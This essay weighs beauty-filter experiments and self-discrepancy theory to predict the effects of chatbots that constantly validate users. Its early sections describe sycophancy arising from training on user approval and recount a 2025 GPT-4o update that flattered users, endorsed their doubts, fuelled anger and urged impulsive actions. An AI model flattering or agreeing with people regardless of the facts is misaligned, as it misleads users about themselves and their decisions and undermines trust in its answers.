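# What beauty filter research predicts about the harms of constant AI validation

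## What do beauty filters and validating chatbots have in common?

A beauty filter is software that makes a person's face or body look more attractive, live on camera or in a photo. A validating chatbot does something similar in words. For example, a user describes a quarrel with their sister and reads that she was unreasonable, or describes a plan to open a café and reads that it is strong. Both give people a flattering version of themselves, and people can get another one a minute later.

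Snapchat brought beauty filters to a mass audience in 2015, and psychologists have since run experiments on them and followed users over time. Trials of validating chatbots date mostly from 2025 and 2026, so little is known about effects that develop slowly. Research on filters might help predict those effects, provided filters and chatbots are alike in the ways that matter.

### What a filter does to a face

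The software finds the face in the picture and lays an invisible mesh of dozens of dots over it. Anything a designer attaches to the mesh, such as dog's ears or a thinner nose, then moves with the face, as MIT Technology Review explained in *Beauty filters are changing the way young girls see themselves*. The mildest beauty filters only smooth the skin. "Distortion" filters enlarge the eyes and lips, slim the jaw and shrink the nose. Facebook banned distortion filters in October 2019, after a public argument about the harm they might do, and allowed them again in August 2020 with a rule against filters that openly promote cosmetic surgery.

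*Filters of Identity* (Doh, Canali and Oliver, 2025) describes how TikTok's Bold Glamour filter lightens the skin, fills out the lips, makes the nose smaller and the eyes larger, and applies different changes depending on whether the software classifies the face as a man's or a woman's. The filter adds no visible overlay, so users may not realise how much it has changed their face.

Other people do find filtered faces better looking. In *What is Beautiful is Still Good* (2024), raters scored the same faces with and without a beauty filter, and the median gain was one point on a seven-point scale. Of the 462 images, none scored lower with the filter and only 18 scored the same. The faces that scored lowest without the filter gained the most, so those people also face the biggest drop when the filter is turned off.

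Live filters differ from selfie editing, which means altering a photo of oneself by hand or with a filter, whether or not one posts it. Someone who edits a photo has usually seen their ordinary face first. A live filter tracks the face through the video stream, so the improved face moves like a reflection and the ordinary one may never appear on screen. The systematic review *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026) separates the two, but many researchers do not. For instance, *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* defines beauty-filter use as choosing, editing and posting photographs, which excludes people who use live filters without posting anything.

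Nobody outside the companies has a good count of beauty filter users. In 2021, Facebook and Instagram claimed that over 600 million people had used at least one of their face and camera effects, and Snapchat claimed 200 million people a day. Those totals include effects such as dog ears, and MIT Technology Review could not get either company to provide separate figures for beauty filters. The most commonly cited figure is that 90% of young women filter or edit their photos before posting. It comes from a report by the sociologist Rosalind Gill, which Lines (2021) summarised for City, University of London. The report is based on 175 young women and nonbinary people in the UK, so it is decent evidence that the habit is common in that group but weak evidence about anyone else.

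### Praise from a machine

AI validation is a chatbot's affirmation of a user's views, actions, feelings or worth, whether deserved or not. Much of it is deserved, as when a chatbot tells someone who has just left a bullying employer that leaving was reasonable. Sycophancy is validation that a chatbot gives because it pleases the user, not because the facts warrant it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it as the behaviour of a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. Users can't tell from the wording alone whether praise is warranted.

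A companion AI is a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, but a general assistant can also become a companion if people use it that way. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in May 2025 that people had come to rely on the chatbot for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

Chatbots can learn to flatter users who never ask for it. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If part of the score comes from users' approval, and users approve slightly more often of answers that agree with them, each round of training nudges the model towards agreement, whether or not the users are right. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model more sycophantic. The update added a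 training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and the other changes in the update together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28, three days after completing the release.

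OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but a few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it released the update on the strength of the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. This is the company's own early diagnosis, and the update combined several changes, including some to the model's memory, so the problem can't be attributed to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. Still, it is a clear case of people liking a product in the short run that its makers soon judged bad for them.

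### Who has compared the two

In July 2025, a professor of communication and technology at Singapore Management University argued in a newspaper column that beauty filters and chatbots both come from a habit of designing tools to please. In the professor's account, companies that depend on subscriptions gain when users feel attached, and agreement makes users feel attached. The professor reasoned that because people who get used to their filtered face come to think less of their real one, people who get used to an agreeable chatbot should expect a similar letdown when something or someone refuses them. The professor considered chatbots the more serious danger because filters don't advise anyone on major decisions.

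The column's evidence on filters was mainly anecdotal, such as a TikTok influencer's horror at her own reflection, and it had no measurements of how a chatbot's praise affects people's views of themselves. It also described flattery as a deliberate choice by the companies. The April 2025 episode only partly fits that description because OpenAI withdrew the flattering version within days, though the commercial incentive exists whether or not anyone sets out to exploit it.

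An essay on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, gets to a similar worry by another road. C.M. Aurin, in *How Language Models Reshape Human Cognition Through Idealized Feedback*, never mentions beauty filters and writes of a mirror instead. A user types a rough thought, U₀. The model returns a more fluent version of it, M(U₀). The user's next thought then draws on both:

U₁ = f(U₀, M(U₀))

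Then the cycle starts again from U₁. Aurin claims that repeated passes move the user towards whatever sounds coherent, with nothing in the loop to check whether it is true, and that people get hooked less on the model than on the articulate version of themselves they see in its replies. Aurin acknowledges that polishing an idea can instead expose how hollow it was. The essay offers an interesting hypothesis but no data, and Aurin admits the irony of having written it in close collaboration with a language model.

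The column and Aurin's essay are about different things. Aurin's essay is about chatbots that rewrite a clumsy paragraph, much as a beauty filter alters a picture and leaves viewers to judge the result. The column is about sycophancy in the ordinary sense, where a chatbot calls the clumsy paragraph brilliant without changing it. It isn't obvious that the two would affect people in the same way.

### Actual, ideal and ought selves

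Both writers assume that a flattering version of oneself does harm by comparison with the real one. *Self-Discrepancy* (Higgins, 1987) presents a theory of such comparisons, based on three ways people see themselves: the actual self (the qualities they believe they have), the ideal self (those they would like to have) and the ought self (those they believe it is their duty to have). The ideal and ought selves can reflect a person's own standards or those they attribute to someone important to them, such as a parent. Higgins predicted that the kind of distress people feel depends on which of these selves they fall short of and whose standards it reflects.

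| Gap | Whose standard | Predicted feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Actual and ideal | One's own | Disappointment, dissatisfaction |
| Actual and ideal | Someone else's | Shame, embarrassment |
| Actual and ought | Someone else's | Fear, a sense of threat |
| Actual and ought | One's own | Guilt, self-contempt |

Higgins reasons that people feel dejected when they fall short of an ideal, because they are missing something good, and agitated when they fall short of a duty, because something bad may follow. Higgins also argues that the gap hurts more when it is larger or comes to mind more easily, as it does when something has reminded them of it recently or often. A phone that shows its owner an improved version of their face several times a day would presumably remind them of the gap.

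To measure the gaps, Higgins asked students to list up to ten traits for each self, counted the pairs that contradicted each other, and subtracted the pairs that agreed. Someone with four contradictions and one agreement scores 3. In one study that Higgins reported, the gap between actual and ideal correlated with disappointment two months later (.30 after allowing for the other measures) but hardly at all with fear and restlessness (−.08). The gap between the actual self and other people's "oughts" correlated with fear and restlessness (.35) but hardly at all with disappointment (.04). Unexpectedly, students further from their own "oughts" reported less guilt. Higgins suggested that people who feel real guilt may avoid expressing it, and called for more research.

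A simpler method is to ask for two ratings on the same scale and subtract one from the other:

gap = ideal rating − actual rating

Suppose a woman rates her face 4 out of 7 and would like it to be a 6, a gap of 2. If a month of using filters makes her want a 7, the gap grows to 3. It also grows to 3 if she still wants a 6 but now sees her face as a 3. Because both changes produce the same gap, researchers need both ratings to know what a filter has done. Praise could shrink the gap to 1 by persuading her that she is a 5.

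Soman and colleagues apply the theory directly to filters. They argue that the improved image can become the user's ideal, and a more tempting one than a film star's face, because it is based on the user's own and so looks attainable. (The "AI self" in their title is a picture or an avatar, and they don't cover chatbots.) The idea is plausible, but they found only eight studies that met their criteria among 624 records from two databases. Their search required some mention of self-discrepancy, self-comparison or a related concept, though, so it would have missed filter experiments that measured only mood or body dissatisfaction.

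The evidence supports the general claim of Higgins's theory better than its specific predictions. *Self-Discrepancy Theory as a Transdiagnostic Framework* (Mason, Smith and colleagues, 2019) pooled 70 studies and found that people with larger gaps had more symptoms of mental illness. The average correlation was .25, between the paper's benchmarks for a small (.10) and a medium (.30) effect. Higgins's theory links anxiety to the "ought" gap, but the gap between actual and ideal was more strongly correlated with both anxiety and depression. This result held after accounting for whether studies used people's own lists of traits or a fixed set of adjectives, so defenders of the theory can't easily attribute it to that difference in method.

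Smaller studies have mixed results. *Do we interpret ambiguity and feel according to how we define ourselves?* found that both gaps were associated with both kinds of symptom. *The differential roles of shame and guilt* supports Higgins. It found a path from the ideal gap through shame to depression and another from the "ought" gap through guilt to anxiety, but the second path is tiny (0.016, with a confidence interval that starts at 0.001). People with a wider gap seem to tend to feel worse, but the type of gap doesn't seem to reliably predict whether they will feel sad or frightened.

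Mason and colleagues used correlations taken at a single point in time, which cannot show that the gap causes the distress. Unhappy people may simply rate themselves lower. They also left out studies of gaps that concern only the body or weight, the gaps a filter would most obviously affect. Their result may therefore apply more directly to chatbots, which comment on the whole person, than to filters.

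Research on filters and chatbots also uses two other measures of effect size. Experimenters often report *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of people's scores). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.5, the average member of the higher-scoring group scores higher than about 69% of the other group. Long-term studies more often report a standardised coefficient. If the coefficient linking filter use to body dissatisfaction is 0.10, for example, people one standard deviation higher in filter use are on average a tenth of a standard deviation higher in body dissatisfaction, when the other factors in the analysis are equal.

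## How do people feel just after using a filter?

Surveys are a poor way to find out what filters do to people, because heavy users may differ from everyone else to begin with. Bugeja, Spirou and Raman (2026), in *The effects of social media and photo-editing applications on body image*, surveyed 169 Australian women aged 18 to 35. Women who edited their selfies more often were more dissatisfied with their bodies, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for self-esteem. Perhaps women with low self-esteem both edit more and like their bodies less. Or editing may lower self-esteem, in which case controlling for it would hide a real effect.

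Experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who uses the filter, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. There are few of them, and Soman and colleagues classed only two of the eight studies they reviewed as experimental. In the experiments on selfies, people mostly feel worse within minutes of posting a selfie, even if they have improved it first. The results are much less consistent for people who improve an image of their face but show it to nobody.

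### Editing a selfie

Tiggemann, Anderberg and Brown (2020), in *Uploading your best self*, asked 130 women aged 18 to 30 to take a selfie on an iPad and gave them ten minutes to edit it. The women used only about four and a half minutes, smoothing their skin, removing dark circles under their eyes and reshaping their faces, according to Flinders University's *Editing selfies is counter productive*. They rated their mood, face and body before and after. Their mood worsened and they became less satisfied with their faces, and facial dissatisfaction rose most among those who edited most heavily.

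The women were still much happier with the edited picture than with the original. A woman could therefore like her picture more after the experiment even though she had become less satisfied with her face, as we would expect if she had started comparing her face to the picture. Thoughts about how other people would judge her and thoughts about making herself look better than she does in real life independently predicted the rise in facial dissatisfaction.

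However, every woman in the experiment both took a selfie and edited it, so taking the selfie could have caused the harm before any editing began. The link with heavier editing doesn't settle this, because a woman who disliked her photo would have had more to fix. Earlier in the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned half the women to look at Instagram pictures of thin women and half to look at pictures of average-sized women. The thin pictures made women feel worse about their faces and bodies, but those women then edited no more than the others did. That is some evidence against the idea that temporary insecurity makes people edit more.

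*"Selfie" harm* (Mills, Musto and colleagues, 2018) did include a group that took no selfie. The researchers randomly assigned 110 female students in Toronto to one of three tasks. The first group took a single headshot and posted it untouched to their Facebook or Instagram profile. The second could take as many photos as they liked and retouch one with an app before posting it. The third read an article about travel. Before the task and about ten minutes later, each woman marked on a line how anxious, confident and attractive she felt. The table gives the average changes, in points out of 100.

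| | Untouched selfie | Retouched selfie | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.0 | +5.5 | −4.9 |
| Confidence | −15.9 | −7.4 | −5.1 |
| Feeling attractive | −6.5 | −6.0 | +1.9 |

Women who posted an untouched selfie felt more anxious, less confident and less attractive afterwards than women who read the article. Retouching seems to have reduced some of these effects. The women who retouched lost about half as much confidence as those who couldn't, and the difference between them and the readers wasn't statistically significant. Their rise in anxiety also fell just short of significance (p = .08). But they felt less attractive by almost exactly as much as the women who posted an untouched photo. Feelings of fatness and satisfaction with body size didn't differ between the groups, which is unsurprising since the photos showed only the head.

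Mills and colleagues report in their abstract that selfies did harm even when women could retouch them, but for the retouching group this is well supported only for feeling less attractive. They suggest that retouching may make women dwell on their flaws, but the retouchers did no worse than the other selfie group on any of the six measures. Both groups probably felt less attractive because of something they shared, such as seeing a photo of themselves or showing it to people they know.

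### Taking, editing or posting

*Posting edited photos of the self* (Wick and Keel, 2020) came closest to separating these steps. The experiment included 80 students, 93% of them women, who all said they already posted edited photos. According to KVIA's *Posting edited selfies on social media may make you more at risk*, the researchers photographed each student against a neutral background and had them look at the picture for one minute. After the students filled in a first questionnaire, the researchers randomly assigned each of them to edit the picture and post it to Instagram, post it unedited, edit it without posting it, or do neither.

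Students who posted an edited picture became more worried about their weight and shape. Posting also reinforced anxiety and urges to exercise and eat less. Students who edited the picture without posting it became less worried about their weight and shape right away and less sad later. Keel added in Florida State University's *Study finds that uploading photos to social media leaves self-image starving* that posting an unedited photo also raised body concerns, but less than posting an edited one.

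Keel's explanation is that people have to list what is wrong with their looks to edit a photo, and that showing the photo to others right afterward isn't very reassuring. But making the list can't be enough to cause the harm, because the students who edited in private didn't feel worse.

This result might differ from that of Tiggemann and colleagues, who found that women felt worse after editing, because of when participants answered the first questionnaire. Wick and Keel's students answered it after looking at an ordinary photo of themselves for a minute. If the photo upset them, their first answers already reflected that, and editing could then make them feel somewhat better. The women in the experiment by Tiggemann and colleagues gave their first ratings before taking a selfie, so the change in their ratings included any shock at seeing it. If this explanation is right, people feel worse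 when they see an ordinary photo of themselves, a little better after editing it and worse again after posting it. The partial benefit of retouching in Toronto fits this pattern.

This explanation is still speculative. None of the three experiments measured people's feelings after each step, and Mills and colleagues suggested testing selfies that people take but don't post. The results also concern different outcomes, weight and shape for Wick and Keel and the face for Tiggemann and colleagues. Sharma and Vidal (2023) reviewed 70 papers in *A scoping literature review of the associations between highly visual social media* and judged the evidence on photo editing to be mixed, with a few studies finding no link to body dissatisfaction.

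Wick and Keel's experiment was also small, with only about 20 students per group. Nine people declined to take part when they read that they might have to post an unedited photo, and two others agreed but dropped out when they learned that they had to. Keel suspects that the experiment understates the harm because the people most anxious about their unedited faces weren't in it. Both dropouts also came from the same group, so its remaining members may have been less anxious than those in the other three groups.

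### Looking through a live filter

People using a live filter can avoid seeing an unfiltered photo of themselves, so if the explanation above is right, live filters should do less harm. Two experiments have tested something close to this, with opposite results.

Makenzie Schroeder of the University of Missouri got the idea for the first study from a TikTok video. In it, a woman used software to shrink her body on screen and called the result her ideal and a motivation to lose weight. Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz proposed the term "social self-comparison" for comparing one's real appearance with a digitally improved version of oneself. They suspected it might be more harmful than comparing oneself with other people.

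*Digitally curated beauty* appeared online in 2024. The study, as Dolan (2025) describes it in *Social self-comparison*, included 187 adults recruited online, mostly women, with an average age of 36. One group tried a filter that slimmed their own face, another watched a video of someone else using the same filter, and a third used a filter that only tinted their picture blue.

People who had slimmed their own face did worst on every outcome:

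- They wanted to lose more weight than the other groups did, and reported a larger gap between their current and ideal body size.
- They showed more self-objectification, which means judging oneself chiefly by how one's body looks to others. When they ranked what mattered to their sense of who they were, they put weight and attractiveness further above things like energy and physical ability.
- They expressed more negative attitudes to fat people. The people who had watched the video did so too, but to a lesser degree.
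- They preferred the filtered version of themselves to the real one by a wider margin, which is less telling, since few people would prefer to be blue.

The design rules out some simpler explanations. The people with the blue tint also saw their own faces on screen, so that alone can't explain the difference. The people who watched the video saw the filter at work, so seeing any slimmed face isn't enough to produce the full effect. Posting can't explain the result either, because the groups didn't differ in who looked at them. *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others* (Reynolds, 2025) also reports that the first group compared their real and filtered faces more often, as the theory of social self-comparison predicts.

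How the filter had these effects is less clear. Soman and colleagues report that it affected body ideals, the wish to lose weight, self-objectification and attitudes to fat people through "body dysmorphic" thoughts. Body dysmorphic disorder is a serious psychiatric condition, but the participants only rated their agreement with statements, such as one about being much happier if they could look just as they wished. They answered all of these questions in one sitting after using the filter, so it is an assumption that the thoughts came first. Wanting to lose weight could equally have made them agree with the statements.

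The contrary result comes from Niu's doctoral dissertation, *Magic Mirror, Magic Mirror, Am I Attractive* (2021). Niu randomly assigned 150 female students at a university in central China to look at themselves on an iPad through either a beauty filter or the ordinary front camera. The filter smoothed and lightened their skin, slimmed their faces, enlarged their eyes and added make-up. Niu told the students they were testing a selfie app, and taped over the shutter button so that nobody could take, edit or post a picture.

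The students who saw the filtered face reported higher appearance self-esteem and a better mood afterwards. Most knew the face was filtered, since 93% of them said that the app was in beauty mode. The more improvement they noticed, the better they felt. Niu had expected students who noticed a lot of improvement to benefit less, because the filtered face would seem out of reach.

Niu explains this using research on how people compare themselves with others. People usually feel plainer after seeing someone better-looking, which psychologists call contrast. But if they see that person as similar to themselves, they may feel better-looking too, which is called assimilation. A filtered face is the user's own face, so assimilation should come easily. However, Soman and colleagues expect the same resemblance to do harm, so resemblance alone can't tell us whether a filter makes people feel better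 or worse.

One of Niu's measures showed the opposite pattern. Niu timed the students as they sorted words, to see how readily they associated themselves with pleasant ones. The test is meant to measure self-esteem that people don't consciously report. Scores fell in both groups, and fell further in the filter group. One explanation, which Niu also gives, is that the filter group happened to start with higher scores, and unusually high scores tend to drift back towards the average. After allowing for the starting scores, Niu found no reliable difference between the groups (p = .31), so the result is weak evidence that the filter made students feel worse in ways they didn't report.

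The positive results also have weaknesses. The filter group began with higher general self-esteem, which Niu corrected for statistically. More importantly, the students rated statements such as "I am pleased with my appearance right now" just after studying a flattering picture of themselves, so some may have been rating the face on the screen. The procedure didn't require them to look at their real face afterwards, as people do when they close the app and walk past a mirror.

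The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz used a slimming filter and asked about weight. Niu used a filter that worked on the whole face, and dropped two questions about body size and shape from the self-esteem scale because they fitted poorly with the rest. A person could feel prettier briefly and still come away wanting to be thinner. Niu's students were also about 19 and came from a country where many selfie apps turn on a beauty filter by default. Most of the adults in the other experiment were old enough to have grown up without filters.

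The effect may also depend on a person's self-esteem. *Augmented self* (2021), a set of three laboratory experiments, compared ordinary mirrors with digital ones that let people try on make-up virtually. The effect on the gap between actual and ideal attractiveness varied with self-esteem. In *How AR Filters Impact People's Self-Image* (2021), Javornik, Marder and colleagues conclude that people with low self-esteem may feel better after using such filters and people with high self-esteem are more likely to feel worse. Niu looked for a similar pattern and didn't find one.

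### How large are the effects?

The much larger body of research on comparing oneself with other people online provides a useful benchmark. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* pooled experiments from 48 articles, with 7,679 participants, in which some people saw social media content about someone who seemed better off than they were. It reports effects as *g*, which is nearly the same as *d* but corrected for small samples. The overall effect on people's feelings and their views of themselves was −0.24. The effect was −0.31 for body image and −0.21 for self-esteem.

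An effect of −0.31 means that the average person who saw the enviable content had a worse body image than about 62% of the comparison group. The effect is small and may be somewhat overstated, because in some of the experiments the comparison group looked at people who seemed worse off, which can make people feel better than usual.

In the experiment by Mills and colleagues, women who posted a retouched selfie scored about 8 points lower on feeling attractive than women who read the article, after adjusting for their initial ratings. That difference is just under 0.4 of a standard deviation based on the spread of the initial ratings, or about 0.54 based on the spread of the changes. The filter in Niu's experiment raised appearance self-esteem by about a third of a standard deviation and mood by about 0.4. The harm in Mills's experiment and the benefit in Niu's are both slightly larger than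 the typical effect of looking at enviable strangers.

However, small experiments make such comparisons unreliable. Mills and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium effect. If the true effect were 0.31, a simple comparison of two groups of 37 women would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time, and usually because chance had exaggerated the effect. The retouched group didn't differ significantly from the readers in anxiety, but a study this small could easily have missed a real difference. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

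### After the first few minutes

Because the researchers assigned the tasks at random, the differences between groups are good evidence that posting a selfie or using a filter can change how people feel within minutes. Only Wick and Keel checked again the next day, and by then the effects had largely faded. But they had asked the students, who normally spent at least an hour a day on Instagram, to stay off social media for those 24 hours, and the break itself might have helped them recover. In ordinary life, many of them would have posted another photo before the effect of the first had worn off.

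The effects of repeated use could add up, or people could get used to filters, and a single session can't show which. Most of the participants also already had experience with filters or edited photos. Wick and Keel recruited only people who already posted edited photos, and Niu's students belonged to a generation that sees filtered versions of itself daily. If years of filters had already changed how participants saw themselves, that change would be present in both the filter group and the control group, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal it. These experiments estimate the effect of using a filter one more time, which could be close to zero even if habitual use had done a lot of harm.

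## Does a filter raise the ideal or lower the view of the real self?

The ideal-actual gap widens if people start to want a better face, or if they start to think less of the one they have. These are different problems, because a friend might convince someone that they underrate their looks, but a person who now wants larger eyes and a narrower jaw could believe the friend and still be dissatisfied.

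*Augmented self* measured the actual and ideal ratings separately in its three experiments. The results don't fit the guess that the filtered face becomes the new ideal.

### Virtual make-up in a mirror

In each experiment, women arrived without make-up and looked at themselves in a mirror. Some saw their ordinary reflection on a tablet, and others saw their face with virtual mascara, eyeshadow, foundation and lipstick. Afterwards they rated how attractive they were and how attractive they would ideally like to be. They had already answered questions about their appearance self-esteem, or how good they generally felt about their looks.

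The first experiment included 111 women, nearly all of them students at a British university. One group studied and described their face with virtual make-up, and another did the same with their ordinary reflection. The main analysis covered the 80 women in these two groups and left out a third group, who thought about their face without a mirror. Among women with high appearance self-esteem, the gap between actual and ideal looks was wider with virtual make-up, mainly because they rated their actual looks lower. The make-up made no reliable difference among those with low appearance self-esteem.

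The next experiment included 76 women at a Norwegian business school. This time the researchers only asked them to look at themselves, not to study or describe anything. The women with high self-esteem showed no reliable change. For those with low self-esteem, the gap between how they thought they looked and how they wanted to look was narrower with virtual make-up. This was mainly because their ideal was lower; they didn't think they looked much better.

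The table shows the difference, in points on a seven-point scale, between women who saw virtual make-up and women who saw their ordinary reflection. "High" and "low" are the 84th and 16th percentiles of appearance self-esteem in each sample. The paper gives the change in the gap and in the rating that produced it, and the change in the other rating follows by subtraction.

| | Actual looks | Ideal looks | Gap |
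|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, high self-esteem | −1.3* | +0.4 | +1.7* |
| Britain, low self-esteem | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Norway, high self-esteem | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Norway, low self-esteem | +0.2 | −1.2* | −1.4* |

*Reported as statistically significant.

Each woman rated herself only once, after looking in the mirror. A fall in the table therefore means a lower rating than similar women gave at the ordinary mirror, not that anyone's opinion of herself dropped during the session. The popular summary by Javornik and colleagues describes a comparison of people before and after using the app, but the experiments didn't include one.

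Neither experiment found that virtual make-up reliably raised women's ideals. One reason may be that women can easily get the same look with real make-up, which they couldn't do with a slimmer jaw. Another may be that ideals take more than a few minutes to change. Soman and colleagues describe a study in which Kumar and Agarwal interviewed 18 heavy users of filters in and around Delhi. The users said that filters had raised their standard of attractiveness, and that comparing themselves with others had made them think less of their real appearance. Some also said that filters inspired them or made them more confident. People can't always tell what has changed their standards, so these interviews are suggestive at best, but they are the most direct evidence here that filters raise the ideal.

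### Why did confident women rate themselves lower?

The researchers had predicted that self-esteem would matter. They reasoned that women who like their looks have a firm idea of their own face, so seeing it realistically altered unsettles them. Women who don't like their looks, they thought, are less attached to them and more open to seeing something different.

A later British experiment with 123 women looked at one step in this explanation. Every woman picked a lipstick and an eyeshadow from an on-screen palette. In the mirror, one group saw their own face with the make-up they had chosen, another saw it with the fixed make-up from the earlier experiments, and a third saw their ordinary reflection. The researchers then asked each woman how closely the face in the mirror matched her ideal.

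Women with high self-esteem thought the fixed make-up took them further from their ideal. They rated their made-up faces as matching that ideal about 1.5 points less well than other women with high self-esteem rated their own bare faces. Women who reported a poorer match also tended to have a wider gap, and the researchers conclude that virtual make-up widens the gap for confident women by making them feel further from their ideal. Among women with low self-esteem, the make-up didn't reliably change the match.

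The confident women liked their bare faces better, so for them the software had not produced an improved face. The researchers had checked the make-up in advance by asking 57 people online to rate photos of four faces with and without it. The raters found only one of the four clearly more attractive with make-up, and the difference for a second narrowly missed statistical significance. Ordinary beauty filters improve faces much more than this. The study's result may show only that people feel less attractive when they see themselves in make-up that doesn't suit them, not that a flattering picture makes the real face look plain.

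On the other hand, women who chose their own lipstick and eyeshadow showed the same pattern, so an unlucky choice of colours can't be the whole explanation. (The foundation and mascara stayed the same for everyone.)

The evidence that a poor match causes the wider gap is also weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned who saw make-up, but they couldn't assign who would think it matched her ideal. A woman who thinks the face in the mirror is far from her ideal is also likely to say she is less attractive than she would like to be, because the two statements mean nearly the same thing. Her answers would agree whichever thought came first. The three groups as a whole also didn't differ reliably in the gap.

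### Do the experiments contradict each other?

They certainly seem to. In the first British experiment, virtual make-up reliably widened the gap for women who scored above 4.55 on appearance self-esteem. In Norway it reliably narrowed the gap for women who scored below 4.83. A woman who scored 4.7 therefore belongs to the group that did worse in Britain and the group that did better in Norway. The equations behind these results are:

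Britain: change in gap = 0.76 × self-esteem − 2.81

Norway: change in gap = 0.86 × self-esteem − 4.88

For a woman who scored 4.7, the British equation predicts a gap 0.8 points wider and the Norwegian one a gap 0.8 points narrower.

But the slopes are almost the same. In both countries, each extra point of self-esteem made the effect of the virtual make-up about 0.8 points less favourable, so confident women got less out of it than insecure women did. The experiments differ in the self-esteem score above which the make-up did harm, which was about 3.7 in Britain and 5.7 in Norway.

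The researchers attribute the difference to their instructions. Women who had to describe their face were thinking about their actual looks, so their rating of those looks changed. Women who only glanced at the mirror were freer to think about what they wanted. This is plausible, and it would matter for everyday filter use, since people sometimes study their filtered face closely and sometimes hardly look at it. But none of the experiments compared the two instructions directly. The samples also came from different countries, and the researchers call for caution and for a study that varies the instructions.

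The British women who had no mirror make the result harder to interpret. On average, women rated their actual looks 3.8 with an ordinary mirror, 3.2 with virtual make-up and 2.8 with no mirror. The make-up therefore seems harmful compared with an ordinary mirror, but not compared with no mirror. Perhaps women felt better after seeing their face than after only thinking about it, and the make-up reduced that benefit. The groups were also small, so chance could explain part of the difference.

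Self-esteem may have mattered simply because women were partly rating the face on the screen. They all wore the same virtual make-up, so their usual opinion of their own face would matter less. In Britain, women who scored a point higher on appearance self-esteem rated their looks about a point higher at the ordinary mirror, but only 0.3 points higher with virtual make-up. In Norway, the mirror stayed beside the computer while the women answered the questions, which makes this sort of confusion easy. If this explanation is right, the apparent fall among confident women might disappear as soon as they put down the tablet.

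All of these estimates are also very imprecise. Each group had roughly 40 women, and it takes many more people to show that an effect depends on self-esteem than to show that it exists. The gap increased by 1.7 points among confident British women (confidence interval 0.8 to 2.7), so the true effect could be moderate or enormous. In Norway, only 26 women had self-esteem scores below the point where the benefit became reliable, and they were divided between two mirrors. In their popular summary, Javornik and colleagues report that the gap was 44% larger for people with high self-esteem and 16% smaller for people with low self-esteem, figures much more precise than the experiments can support.

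*When Realities Clash* (Ross, 2025), a master's thesis, found the same pattern with self-esteem in a survey of 289 American filter users recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Using filters to present an ideal or false self was associated with a narrower gap among people with low self-esteem and a wider one among people with high self-esteem. This mildly supports the theory, but the participants chose how much they used filters, and Niu's experiment showed no such pattern.

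Taken at face value, the make-up experiments suggest that a single look at an altered face can hurt secure people more than insecure people. Filters may still be bad for insecure people in the long run, because someone who feels closer to their ideal with a filter on has a good reason to keep using it.

### People use filters for different reasons

The laboratory experiments gave everyone the same reason to look in the mirror, but outside the laboratory people use filters for different reasons, such as hiding their skin or looking like a lizard. For *What lies behind the filter?*, Javornik, Marder and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten British users and then surveyed 536 people who had used an Instagram face filter in the previous month. They asked about nine motives for using filters, including three kinds of self-presentation: showing one's true self, an ideal self, or a transformed self,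 meaning another version of oneself to try out.

Soman and colleagues found that people who used filters to show an ideal self were less accepting of themselves (a coefficient of −0.27). People who used them to show their true self or a transformed self were more accepting (about 0.15 in each case) and in a slightly better mood. Showing an ideal self was associated with more frequent filter use, but showing one's true self wasn't. Silliness was a separate motive, so showing a transformed self doesn't just mean playing with filters like dog ears.

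This doesn't show that idealised filters make people reject themselves. Soman and colleagues point out that everybody in the survey used filters, so it can't show whether idealised use is worse than no use. The causation may also run the other way, since people who don't accept how they look have an obvious reason to want to show others something better.

Another survey in the same review addresses part of this problem better. Caravelli and colleagues asked 340 students at San Diego State University how often they used TikTok filters that improved their appearance and how often they used "goofy" ones. Students who used either kind more often tended to be more concerned about their body image. When the researchers analysed the two kinds together, only use of the appearance-improving filters was still linked to greater concern. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because people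 who enjoy filters in general worry more about their bodies, but people who want to look better may still be more likely both to worry and to use these filters.

Soman and colleagues base the main conclusion of their October 2026 review partly on these surveys. They suggest that harm is concentrated in images that idealise the user, and that other altered images of oneself are neutral or even helpful. Apart from the make-up experiments, they list only one of their eight studies as a randomised experiment, the slimming-filter study by Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz.

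The evidence that other altered images are harmless is thin. In one of the eight studies, 32 people played games over video calls, sometimes with live video and sometimes with a cartoon avatar they had designed. They reported much higher self-esteem with the avatar (*d* = 1.05). But the avatar also covered their face, and many people would be glad not to see themselves on a video call. Another study showed 60 people a virtual body based on a scan of their own. It mainly tested how far they identified with the body and how accurately they judged its weight, so it provides little evidence about dissatisfaction.

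The contrast between idealised and other images therefore comes largely from comparing studies that used different technologies, tasks and questions. A better test would keep the technology the same and vary only how flattering the image is. Soman and colleagues propose such experiments and present their conclusion as a hypothesis to be tested. The Norwegian result fits poorly with that conclusion, because women with low self-esteem had a narrower gap after seeing a version of themselves that the designers meant to be prettier. In one passage the review describes the make-up experiments as showing a wider gap, but its table correctly records the Norwegian reduction.

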